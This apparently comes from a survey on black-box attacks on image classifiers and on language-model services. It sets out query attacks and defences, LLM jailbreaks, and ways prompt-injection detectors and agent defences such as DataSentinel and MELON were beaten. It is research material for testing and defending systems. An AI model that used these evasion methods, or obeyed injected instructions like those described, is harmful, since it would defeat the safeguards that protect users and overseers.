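Here μ is the size of the change, and f is the margin, meaning the true class's score minus the best rival's. The attack succeeds when f falls below zero. Each pair of queries gives the slope along one direction, and averaging over many directions approximates the gradient. The Square attack alters a random square of the image and keeps the change if the margin falls, without estimating a gradient. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) ran the Square attack and a gradient-estimation attack called NES against an undefended classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Both always succeeded when no pixel value could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Square attack needed 77 queries on average,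 and NES needed 1,032.

When the service returns only a label, each query shows only which side of the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, an image is on. Small changes to a typical photograph don't change its label, so the attacker learns nothing from them. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) solved this with the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, such as random noise. At each step, the attack moves the image a little in a random direction and a little towards the original photograph, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The image moves along the boundary and gradually comes to resemble the original. The final distortions were similar to those of white-box attacks, and the attack also worked on two commercial models.

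HopSkipJump, a faster label-only attack, repeats three steps:

1. Blend the current adversarial image with the original, and use binary search to find the point where the label changes.
2. Send many slightly altered copies of the image at that point. Add up the alterations that gave a wrong label and subtract the others. The sum points roughly away from the boundary, into the region of wrong labels.
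3. Move a short way in that direction, then search again.

The copies in step 2 are informative because the image is on the boundary, where about half of all small changes alter the label.

A transfer attack relies on a surrogate model and needs no queries until the attacker submits the finished image. Its success depends on how closely the surrogate's mistakes match the target's.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in *SoK* and showed that success depends heavily on what the classifier returns. For targeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries, the best label-only method succeeded about 20% of the time, while methods that used every class's score almost always succeeded. Many real services return scores for only the top few classes. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square attack to use only the top score, but it mostly did worse than a label-only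 attack. They concluded that researchers had neglected this setting, not that a single score is useless.

They also found that evaluations often underestimate attackers. Transfer attacks fooled the surrogate almost immediately, but their success against the hidden target kept rising long afterwards. One attack's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when run for longer. Success against an adversarially trained target, however, peaked after about ten steps, and the attacker could not tell from any measurement on the surrogate when to stop.

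Suya and colleagues combined methods by first trying images made on four surrogates, then using the Square attack on those that failed to transfer. The combination always succeeded and took 117 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for the Square attack alone.

Most of these results come from undefended classifiers. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani and Ghamizi (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks against eight ImageNet defences and found that even the most advanced attacks were largely ineffective against simple adversarially trained models. The success of transfer attacks depended heavily on whether the surrogate was about as robust as the target.

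### Why an unknown preprocessor wastes queries

Every query attack relies on small changes to the uploaded picture reaching the classifier. Real services usually crop, resize or compress the picture first, which turns many different uploads into the same image. If two queries differ only in ways that the preprocessor removes, the attacker learns nothing new from the second answer.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured the effect on ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet classifier. With 5,000 queries per image, HopSkipJump fooled the classifier alone at a mean L2 distortion of 3.6. When a bilinear resizer, which averages neighbouring pixels, first shrank the images from 1,024 pixels square to 224, the mean distortion rose to 25.5, about seven times as much.

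Nearest-neighbour, the simplest resizer, keeps about one pixel in 21 and discards the rest. An attacker who doesn't know this spreads the perturbation over all the pixels. To change the surviving pixels by the same total amount, the whole perturbation has to be 1,024/224, or about 4.6, times as large. That predicts a distortion of 16.5, the same value Sitawarin and colleagues measured after tuning the attack. With its default settings, the attack needed 28.5.

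The unaware attack never did as well as one that took the preprocessor into account, even with more queries. Tests with another label-only attack, QEBA, used from 500 to 50,000 queries, and the distortion levelled off after about 10,000. A defender who ran only the unaware attack could easily mistake ordinary resizing for a strong defence.

Preprocessing interferes with finished adversarial images as well. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that routine steps, particularly image compression, can make images from black-box attacks significantly less effective. For transfer attacks on face recognition, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) proposes averaging the attack's loss over many face croppers and resizing methods, much like EOT. The attacker then doesn't have to know which preprocessor the target uses, but the perturbation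 has to work with all of them.

### Identifying the preprocessor

Sitawarin and colleagues first identify the preprocessor by guessing and checking. They start with any two images that get different labels and make a third by taking each pixel at random from one or the other. The third image replaces whichever of the two has the same label, roughly halving the number of pixels that differ. They repeat this until only one pixel differs, then halve that pixel's difference until it is 1/255, the smallest step an image file can record. The search takes about 40 queries.

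The two images are now almost identical but have different labels, so they lie very close to the boundary, on opposite sides. Almost any change that reaches the classifier is likely to push both onto the same side.

To test a guess, the attacker alters both images in ways that the guessed preprocessor would remove. If the guess is nearest-neighbour resizing to 224 pixels, for example, the attacker changes only pixels that this resizer would discard. The attacker can prepare these changes offline, without using any queries, and then submits the two altered images:

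- If the guess is right, the classifier receives exactly what it received before, and both labels stay the same.
- If the guess is wrong, some of the changes get through, and at least one label will probably flip.

A wrong guess can pass one test by luck, so the attacker repeats the test with new alterations. If each test catches a wrong guess half the time, seven tests reduce the chance of accepting it to below 1%.

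Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on models that the public can query on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, choosing ten at random for each experiment:

| What the attacker has to identify | Mean number of queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing, from a list of common sizes and methods | 49 |
| Cropping, any size | 52 |
| JPEG compression, any quality from 50 to 100 | 70 |
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |

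The last figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 543. Even so, 632 queries is about an eighth of the number the attack uses on one image, and the attacker needs to make them only once per system.

### Attacking the processed image

Once the attacker knows how the service resizes images, they can shrink the photograph themselves and attack the small version. The service accepts images of any size, and the resizer doesn't change an image that is already 224 pixels square, so every query reaches the classifier as the attacker sent it.

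This produces a small adversarial image z′, but the attacker wants a full-sized one close to the original photograph x. For nearest-neighbour resizing, they copy the new values into the pixels that the resizer keeps. More generally, resizing multiplies the image by a matrix M, and the closest full-sized image that shrinks to z′ is

x′ = x + M⁺(z′ − Mx)

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which picks the smallest change that has the required effect. (This ignores the limits on pixel values.)

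Rounding and JPEG compression need a different method, because their outputs are not continuous and an ordinary attack can't move freely among them. Here the attacker applies the preprocessor to each slightly altered copy before sending it, and estimates the gradient from the changes that survive. A smooth approximation of the preprocessor then converts the result into a change to the original pixels, as in BPDA. These are the mean L2 distortions for untargeted HopSkipJump after tuning:

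| Preprocessor | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic resizing | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resizing | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

When the attacker knew the preprocessor, the distortion needed to fool the system fell most or all of the way back to the bare classifier's 3.6. Bilinear resizing kept a small advantage because it averages four pixels at a time, and shifting an average can take up to twice the L2 distortion of shifting one pixel. JPEG compression made the system easier to fool for an attacker who knew about it, possibly because rounding can turn a tiny change near a threshold into a larger one.

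Compressors built on neural networks gave more mixed results. With one, knowing the preprocessor reduced the distortion only from 25.1 to 15.8, and from 78.6 to 75.8 in a targeted QEBA attack. With another, at a stronger compression setting, the distortion fell from 32.7 to 6.6. These networks alter an image again each time they process it, so an attacker can't simply send one that is already compressed. Attackers also gained less when Sitawarin and colleagues chained several preprocessors. For resizing, cropping and JPEG together, targeted distortion fell from 283 to 154.

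In 2022, *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* had already attacked a resizer and classifier together using only output labels, including on a commercial image service. Sitawarin and colleagues extended the approach to other preprocessors and added the step that identifies them.

That step works only if the attacker can list the candidate preprocessors. A company's own unusual preprocessor would not be on a list of common ones, though the company would then be relying on the secrecy of its design. The attacker must also be able to find changes that the guessed preprocessor removes. This is easy for common image operations but would be infeasible for something like a cryptographic hash. The system must also give the same answer to the same image every time. If the labels of the two test images flip at random, even a correct guess can look wrong.

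### Adding noise to every query

Random noise is cheap to add and needs no retraining. Qin and colleagues add fresh Gaussian noise to each image before classifying it, so an attacker who estimates a slope from scores now gets

[f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / μ · u

where v₁ and v₂ are the defender's random draws and ν sets their size. If the attacker uses μ = 0.001 and the defender uses ν = 0.02, the noise is 20 times larger than the change that the attacker is trying to measure.

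*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reported that even small noise stopped most query attacks. Qin and colleagues point out that such tests overlooked attackers who make larger changes to the image between queries. When the size of the attacker's changes (μ) and the size of the defence's noise (ν) were both 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But larger changes make the attacker's estimate of the slope less accurate. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

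The attacker can also send the same image several times and average the scores, which is EOT applied to queries. With ten repeats and the same limit of 10,000 queries, the Square attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 30.1% to 12.1%. NES gained less, going from 48.4% to 34.2% even with ten times as many queries. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect, but an attacker is free to choose whichever method works best. They tested seven attacks, tuning the size of the changes and the number of repeats for each. The last column shows the most successful one for each defence:

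| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean images | Best attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 100% |
| Noise | 93.6% | 95% |
| Larger noise, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 92.4% | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 52% |
| Adversarial training and larger noise | 87.4% | 27% |

Noise alone therefore did little against the best attack, but it was a useful addition to adversarial training. Fine-tuning helped by letting the defender use more noise, whereas in Gao and colleagues' white-box tests it removed most of the protection. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) instead add noise to the classifier's hidden layers. They report better resistance to both score-based and label-only attacks, with minimal loss of accuracy.

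Another option is to leave the image alone and falsify the scores. A defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) keeps the label correct but reports a misleading margin. Its simplest version divides the margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each:

reported margin = 2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

where L is the true margin and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 1, a true margin of 2.7 becomes 2.3, and a better image for the attacker, with a margin of 2.4, becomes 2.6. An attacker trying to lower the margin would reject the better image. But an attacker who knows this can look for higher margins instead.

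A later version of AAA mixes rising and falling stretches to stop both strategies. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, beat it by switching direction whenever the search stalled, which cut accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their replacement breaks the reported margin into many short, disconnected pieces, so the attacker can't tell which direction is better. It did well against adaptive attacks in their own tests, but falsifying scores has no effect on an attacker who uses only labels. Fu and colleagues describe adaptive black-box attacks as largely unexplored, so many published defences may not have faced a serious one.

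### Noise against attacks that see only labels

HopSkipJump is fragile when labels are random, because a single wrong label can send its binary search to the wrong part of the image space. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, a 20-step search has only a 36% chance of getting every label right.

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) redesigns the attack for noisy answers. Its binary search keeps a probability for each possible location of the boundary and updates these probabilities after every answer, so one error does little harm. The search also estimates how noisy the answers are, and the attack uses this estimate to decide how many altered copies to send. If the system flips labels with probability ε, a gradient estimate of the same quality needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many copies, which is 1.6 times as many when ε is 10% and 25 times when it is 40%.

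They compared the attacks on MNIST. The figures are median distortions, scaled by image size:

| Labels flipped | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Sending each query three times and taking the majority label helped, but it used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump because it repeated queries even when the answer was not in doubt.

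Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested dropout, Gaussian noise, and random cropping and resizing, and concluded that these defences offer "almost no extra robustness" to label-only attacks. But they measured how much an image must change before the wrong label becomes as likely as the true one. Just past that point, the system still gives the right label almost half the time, so an attacker who needs a reliable result has to change the image more. At the highest noise levels, the attack could also need a million queries for one image. That took a few minutes at most on the researchers' own GPU, but a paid service could charge for every query.

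With a limited number of queries, noise does provide some protection, at a cost. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, gave PopSkipJump 20,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10. They also tried adding noise only when the classifier's confidence was below a threshold. Most ordinary photographs get high confidence, while a label-only attacker has to work near the boundary, where confidence is low. The undefended classifier's accuracy on clean images was 95%:

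| Noise level | When the system adds noise | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Always | 94% | 53% |
| 0.05 | Always | 82% | 71% |
| 0.07 | Always | 65% | 60% |
| 0.02 | Confidence below 97% | 94% | 62% |
| 0.05 | Confidence below 80% | 94% | 59% |

At its highest level, constant noise reduced accuracy by almost 30 percentage points and raised robustness by only about 13. Selective noise seems to offer a better trade-off, but Zimmer and colleagues measured robust accuracy on just 100 images. With a sample that small, a figure near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so the improvement from 53% to 62% could be partly due to chance.

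On ImageNet, PopSkipJump failed on 97% of images even with no defence and 40,000 queries. It probably needs more queries than that for images that large. The classifier was probably not robust enough to explain the failures, since Sitawarin and colleagues fooled a different ImageNet classifier with small distortions and 5,000 queries. Attacks that use only labels often send up to tens of thousands of very similar images, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026), and a service that compares incoming queries may detect them.

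## Attacking a language-model system that can only be queried

An attacker who queries an image service can change a few pixels and see how the score changes. Text can't be changed in such small steps, and a chat service usually returns an answer or a refusal, without a score. The service may also run a filter, a paraphraser and a language model in sequence without showing the attacker any of them.

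### What the attacker cannot see

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, describe a typical black-box setting. The attacker can send any text and see the final outcome, but has no access to the model's parameters, the safety classifier's internals or any intermediate text. The system holds back the reply until the defence has decided, so the attacker never sees half an answer. Each hidden part takes something away from the attacks that work in white-box tests:

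| Hidden part | What the attacker loses |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters | The gradient that GCG uses to shortlist tokens, and usually the probabilities it uses to compare suffixes |
| The filter and its threshold | The score that a combined loss needs, and any idea of how low it has to go |
| The paraphraser and its instructions | A way to search for text that the paraphraser will reproduce |
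| Which component refused | A clue to which part of the attack needs changing |

An attacker who adds a fluency penalty to get past a hidden perplexity filter has to guess how fluent the prompt must be. The filter blocks the prompt if it isn't fluent enough, but making it more fluent than necessary rules out tokens that would have helped the jailbreak. With a hidden paraphraser, a failed attempt could mean that the paraphraser removed the adversarial string or that the string reached the model and had no effect.

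An attacker learns little from a refusal that gives no reason. Suppose an attack has to pass a filter, still work after paraphrasing and get the model to comply, and each step depends on a separate choice among ten wordings. If the service revealed which step had failed, the attacker could settle one choice at a time and finish within 30 tries. If every failure produces the same refusal, the attacker may have to try all 1,000 combinations.

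Services usually return more than a bare refusal. A refusal in the model's own words, or a partial answer, gives an attacker more information than a stock message does. Even a single yes or no per query can be enough. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an automated attack that beat deployed classifiers using only whether they flagged each query, though it triggered many flags.

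### The price of a suffix

Jain and colleagues were optimistic about text defences largely because attacking them takes so much computation. GCG runs for 500 steps and tests 512 candidate suffixes at each, so optimising one suffix against two models takes 500 × 512 × 2 = 512,000 evaluations. Jain and colleagues give the total as 513,000, and the extra 1,000 would match one gradient computation per step on each model. They put this at five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an image attack, which can succeed after a single gradient computation.

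That comparison is with an undefended image classifier. Attacks on defended ones, such as those behind diffusion purifiers, can cost far more.

Jain and colleagues would replace the perturbation budget, which makes little sense for text, with a limit on the number of model evaluations. A defence is then useful if it makes attacks take many more evaluations, even if they remain possible. But computationally demanding attacks also hinder the defender, because adversarial training needs fresh attacks at every step. This is practical for images, but not for language models, where finding one suffix can take hours on several GPUs.

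Jain and colleagues also draw on experience with images to argue for aiming at grey-box security. After a decade of work, nobody had achieved full white-box robustness, but companies were already using systems such as Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID, which the researchers say owe much of their security to hidden parameters. A language-model service could also rely on hidden parameters, provided that attacks developed on surrogate models don't carry over to it. The researchers left open whether they do, and whether anyone could prove that attacking a given defence takes some minimum effort.

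### Does a day of computing count as security?

Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography. But breaking a good cipher would take more computation than current technology can deliver, whereas anyone with money can rent a cluster of GPUs for 24 hours. They therefore ask whether a defence can be beaten at all, and leave how much computation this takes to later research. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) takes the more moderate position that secrecy is acceptable as one measure among many but risky as the main protection.

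Later measurements support the critics' view on compute. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports that running GCG separately on 100 prompts took 18 to 24 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, depending on the model, or 11 to 14 minutes per prompt. Optimising a universal suffix took four to six hours per model, but the suffix can be reused across requests, so the compute time per request becomes very small.

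The algorithms have also improved. *Mask-GCG* (2025) lists several faster variants, including one that uses a small draft model to narrow the candidates. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explores many short searches instead of one long one, and reports higher success rates in less time.

In 2023, Jain and colleagues cited diffusion purification as a defence that nobody had broken, perhaps only because attacking it took too much compute. Kassis and colleagues later attacked it successfully with one GPU.

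Their suggestion to measure attacks by computation is still useful. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) does this for three kinds of jailbreak. It finds that on large models GCG spends almost all of its computation testing candidates, so a more efficient gradient step would hardly help.

None of this lets an attacker run GCG on a model whose parameters are hidden. The grey-box argument therefore depends more on whether attackers need GCG than on how much compute it takes.

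### Attacks that need no gradient

Attacks led by a language model, such as PAIR and TAP, need only the target's replies. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) measured the computation for one step of several attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

| Operation | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| One GCG step | 330 trillion |
| One PAIR step | 97 trillion |
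| Generating one answer of 256 tokens | 3.8 trillion |

At these rates, 100 PAIR steps would take about one-seventeenth of the computation of 500 GCG steps. PAIR also works on a service whose parameters are hidden.

As Jain and colleagues expected, a hidden paraphraser may well be harder to attack with gibberish strings, but it barely affected TAP in the Gemini tests.

Some defences hold up better. Yin and colleagues' DoubtProbe breaks a prompt into labelled parts, writes a new prompt from those parts alone, and blocks the original if the new one lacks important content. A request hidden in code or an elaborate structure should lose content in this process. A separate check judges the original prompt directly. The system refused about 2% of harmless prompts.

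DoubtProbe was tested against three black-box attacks that could revise their prompts after each response. On 100 harmful requests, an attack that mutates templates succeeded 4% of the time, PAIR 10%, and the genetic version of AutoDAN 22%. These rates show real resistance to general-purpose attacks. But none of the three was redesigned around DoubtProbe's two checks, and PAIR's attacker model was Vicuna-13B, from 2023.

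### A secret key in the attacker's reach

Some defences rely on a secret built into the checking procedure. Data Sentinel, by Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, screens outside text for prompt injections before an application's main model reads it:

1. The system draws a random string, the secret key.
2. It gives a detector model the text to be screened, preceded by an instruction to repeat the key and ignore what follows.
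3. If the detector's answer contains the key, the text passes. Otherwise the system assumes that the detector obeyed an instruction hidden in the text, and blocks it.

Liu and colleagues trained the detector to be easy to hijack, so that a hidden instruction would distract it from the key. They alternated between optimising injections to evade the detector and updating the detector to catch them. They assumed the attacker knew everything except the key. The detector had a false positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. It also caught adaptive attacks, as long as the injected task differed from the application's own task.

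An attacker can't guess a key of seven capital letters, because there are about eight billion possibilities. But the attacker doesn't need to know the key, because it is in the same prompt as the attacker's text and the detector can read both. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that an injected instruction can get the detector to output the key.

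They split the detector's errors into two parts. Let ε₁ be the chance that the detector ignores an injected instruction and repeats the key as told, and ε₂ the chance that it obeys the injected instruction. Then

miss rate for an ordinary injection = ε₁

miss rate for an injection that asks for the key = ε₁ + ε₂

If ε₁ is 5% and ε₂ is 90%, the detector misses 5% of ordinary injections and 95% of adaptive ones. Training the detector to be easier to hijack lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂, so it catches more ordinary injections but fewer adaptive ones.

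Choudhary and colleagues used only queries and a handwritten text, with no optimisation, though they assumed the attacker knew the form of the detection instruction. In a test with 500 random keys, the detector output the key 94% of the time on average. Its detection rate was between 1% and 13% for six of the seven injected tasks and 53.5% for the seventh, summarisation, which Liu and colleagues had used in training. The main model carried out the injected task up to 88% of the time. Compared with the same model before training, the detector was about one percentage point better on existing attacks and up to 88 points worse on the new one.

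Nasr and colleagues also beat Data Sentinel, using an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. They made sentiment-analysis applications detect spam, and spam detectors judge sentiment, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. One successful text presented the new task as a version of the old one, which is close to the weakness that Liu and colleagues had acknowledged. But the attacking model's score depended partly on how likely the detector was to produce the secret key, which an outsider could not measure. Choudhary and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that the secret key fails to stop an attacker who can only send queries.

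### Running the agent twice

MELON protects agents that use tools. It assumes that if an agent makes the same tool call with and without the user's request, something in the retrieved text probably caused the call. *MELON* (2025) describes a second, "masked" run in which a neutral prompt replaces the user's request. *MetaPI* (2026) explains that the defence repeats this after each of the agent's responses, presenting everything the tools have returned so far as the contents of a file. It records the tool calls from all the masked runs and flags any real call that closely resembles one of them.

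An injected instruction gets past MELON only if it works in the real run but not in the masked one. The defence keeps the wording of the masked run secret, which should make the two runs hard to tell apart.

Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time on an agent running Llama-3.3-70B, even though the attacking model was given no information about MELON. By chance, it found texts that triggered the tool call only when the user's request was present. Such texts may be fairly easy to find, because many injections pose as a necessary step in the user's task and make little sense without it. When the attacking model was given full details of the paper and the code, it soon found texts that had a different effect in the masked run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

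Secrecy was therefore worth 19 percentage points, and about three in four attacks still worked. The results for four agents show what MELON did achieve. In the last two columns, the first figure is without MELON and the second is with it:

| Agent's model | Static attack on MELON | Search attack on MELON | Median queries per success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 13 → 20 | 74% → 58% |
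| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 58 → 110 | 72% → 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23% | 95% | 14 → 13 | 57% → 58% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 0% | 84% | 37 → 77 | 73% → 60% |

MELON stopped the static attack completely on three of the agents. It roughly doubled the number of queries the search needed on two agents, but even 110 queries is little work for a program.

A different adaptive attack did much worse on the same set of office and travel tasks, succeeding against MELON only about 5% to 17% of the time, depending on the agent's model (*ROPE*, 2026). Since a real attacker can choose the better method, Nasr and colleagues' figures are the safer guide.

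### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an agent to read, watched what the agent did, and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was active.

The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, each pairing a task with a model and a defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. In every scenario, at least one competition participant succeeded.

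The 100% is the participants' combined success rate, which can be much higher than a typical individual's. If each of 100 participants had an independent 5% chance of solving a scenario, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one of them solved it. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best solved 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search also ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would improve its results considerably. Still, a popular product also faces many attackers, and one successful attack is enough if the person who finds it shares it.

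The competition also shows that a defence can be broken and still make attacks succeed less often. In the one scenario used to test MELON, the share of successful submissions on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4% with the defence on. There was no sign of a benefit on GPT-5 with little reasoning, where the share went from 1.9% to 2.4%. With some other defences the share rose, as with spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it went from 28.8% to 43.7%. Participants chose what to attempt and how often, so differences in skill and practice could explain such a rise.

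Nasr and colleagues describe the participants' information and feedback as limited, but participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Someone who plants an instruction in a stranger's email normally sees nothing the agent does, but can open an account with the same product and practise on it first.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker can also develop the attack on another model first, as Zou and colleagues did with their suffixes. A later survey, *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), found that the attack that transferred best succeeded only about 43% of the time on other models.

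An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on which model they start from. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

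They then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model and one of the easiest to fool, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Forty-four is a small sample, and participants could reuse a successful idea on several models, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported the same pattern in an earlier competition, and also found that models from one developer tend to share weaknesses.

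Djilani and Ghamizi found a similar pattern for images, where transfer depended on the surrogate being about as robust as the target. Hidden parameters therefore offer some protection to a company with an unusually robust model, because attacks developed on weaker open models mostly fail against it. The protection is much weaker once somebody finds an attack by querying the robust model directly, since that attack will probably work on many other systems too. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, found 63 nearly identical texts that between them had beaten nine models, in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

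Attackers can build surrogates for filters as well as for models. Yao, Xia and colleagues (*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, 2025) trained a close imitation of a hidden filter from its observed decisions. Researchers have also published staged attacks that defeat several layers of safeguards, with some success even when the attacker had no access to the target pipeline.

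## Watching and limiting the attacker's queries

An attacker who can only send queries has to send many of them, and most are slight variations on one picture or prompt. A filter that judges each input alone can't detect this pattern. A stateful defence records past queries and checks them for signs that someone is searching for an input that works, so it can act before the attacker finds one.

### A history for each account

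Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built such a defence for an image classifier:

1. A neural network called a similarity encoder turns each uploaded picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The system finds the 50 most similar lists among the same account's earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the system closes the account and clears its history.

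They trained the encoder on pairs of pictures. Let a and a′ be its outputs for a picture and an altered copy, such as a rotated or brightened one, and let b and c be its outputs for two unrelated pictures. Training reduces

loss = ‖a − a′‖² + max(0, m² − ‖b − c‖²)

The first term pulls copies together, and the second pushes unrelated pictures apart until the distance between them is at least m. Comparing raw pixels would be easier to evade, because shifting a picture slightly changes many pixel values.

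Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they were all sent in random order. Existing attacks still always succeeded, but the Boundary Attack averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections for each adversarial image, and NES averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it can flag at most one query in every 51, and both attacks triggered it about that often. If the attacker lost one account per detection, the Boundary Attack would use up nearly 300 accounts on a single image.

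Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own defence with a method they named query blinding. The attacker alters the picture before sending it, for example by changing the brightness, so that the answer still indicates how the classifier would label the original. Their best version used a neural network to make the alterations. It succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average, compared with 12 when they replaced the defence's encoder with plain pixel distance.

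They also calculated how much time or money an attacker would need to avoid 97 detections, assuming the attacker somehow knew when each was coming. If the service stores queries for 100 hours, waiting for the history to expire each time would take more than a year. If it stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push out the old ones with random pictures for about $1,500 in total. Without the defence, their best attack would cost about $20.

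### Fingerprints compared across all accounts

A new account starts with an empty history, so an attacker with many accounts can continue the same search from one to the next. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compared each query with those from every user. To make this fast, their system reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

1. Round the pixel values, in steps of 50 on the scale from 0 to 255, so that very small changes mostly disappear.
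2. Slide a window along the pixel values and compute a hash of each window's contents, mixed with a secret random value. A hash is a number that is easy to compute from data but practically impossible to reverse. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so windows of 20 give 3,053 hashes.
3. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any one stored fingerprint.

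If an attacker changes every pixel value by 1, about one value in 50 crosses a rounding boundary, so a window of 20 values stays the same with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Roughly 33 of the 50 hashes should then match, which is enough to reject the query.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, although the Boundary Attack took between 19 and 48 queries on average to detect. The false positive rate was below 0.1%. Blacklight recognised at least 95% of the individual queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack, where the figure ranged from 62% to 95%. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

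On CIFAR-10, the 2019 detector recognised less than 2% of the attack queries, because it clears its history after every detection. Attackers who kept going after each detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

Li and colleagues reject queries instead of closing accounts, partly because attackers can create more accounts and partly because a user then loses only one answer to a false alarm. The system has to clear its records periodically to save space. If it did so once a day, an attacker who stopped at each rejection and resumed after the next clearing would need about three years to complete the fastest of the five attacks.

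### Learning how different is different enough

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew everything about the defence except the secret random value. This attacker changed each query just enough to share no hashes with earlier ones, but the accumulated changes exceeded the perturbation budget after 23 queries.

However, only the finished adversarial image has to stay within the budget, so the attacker's exploratory queries can be much further from the original. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, noticed that every rejection reveals something about what the defence considers similar. Their attacks use early rejections to estimate how far apart queries must be, then search with queries spaced about that far apart, replacing any that the defence still rejects. Wider spacing makes the attacker's measurements less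 accurate, so the attacker aims for the smallest spacing that usually avoids rejection.

These are success rates against Blacklight. SurFree is a label-only attack that needs relatively few queries:

| Attack and images | Unmodified | Query blinding | Tuned to the defence | Mean queries per tuned success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 33% | 93% | 218 |
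| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| NES, ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| SurFree, ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
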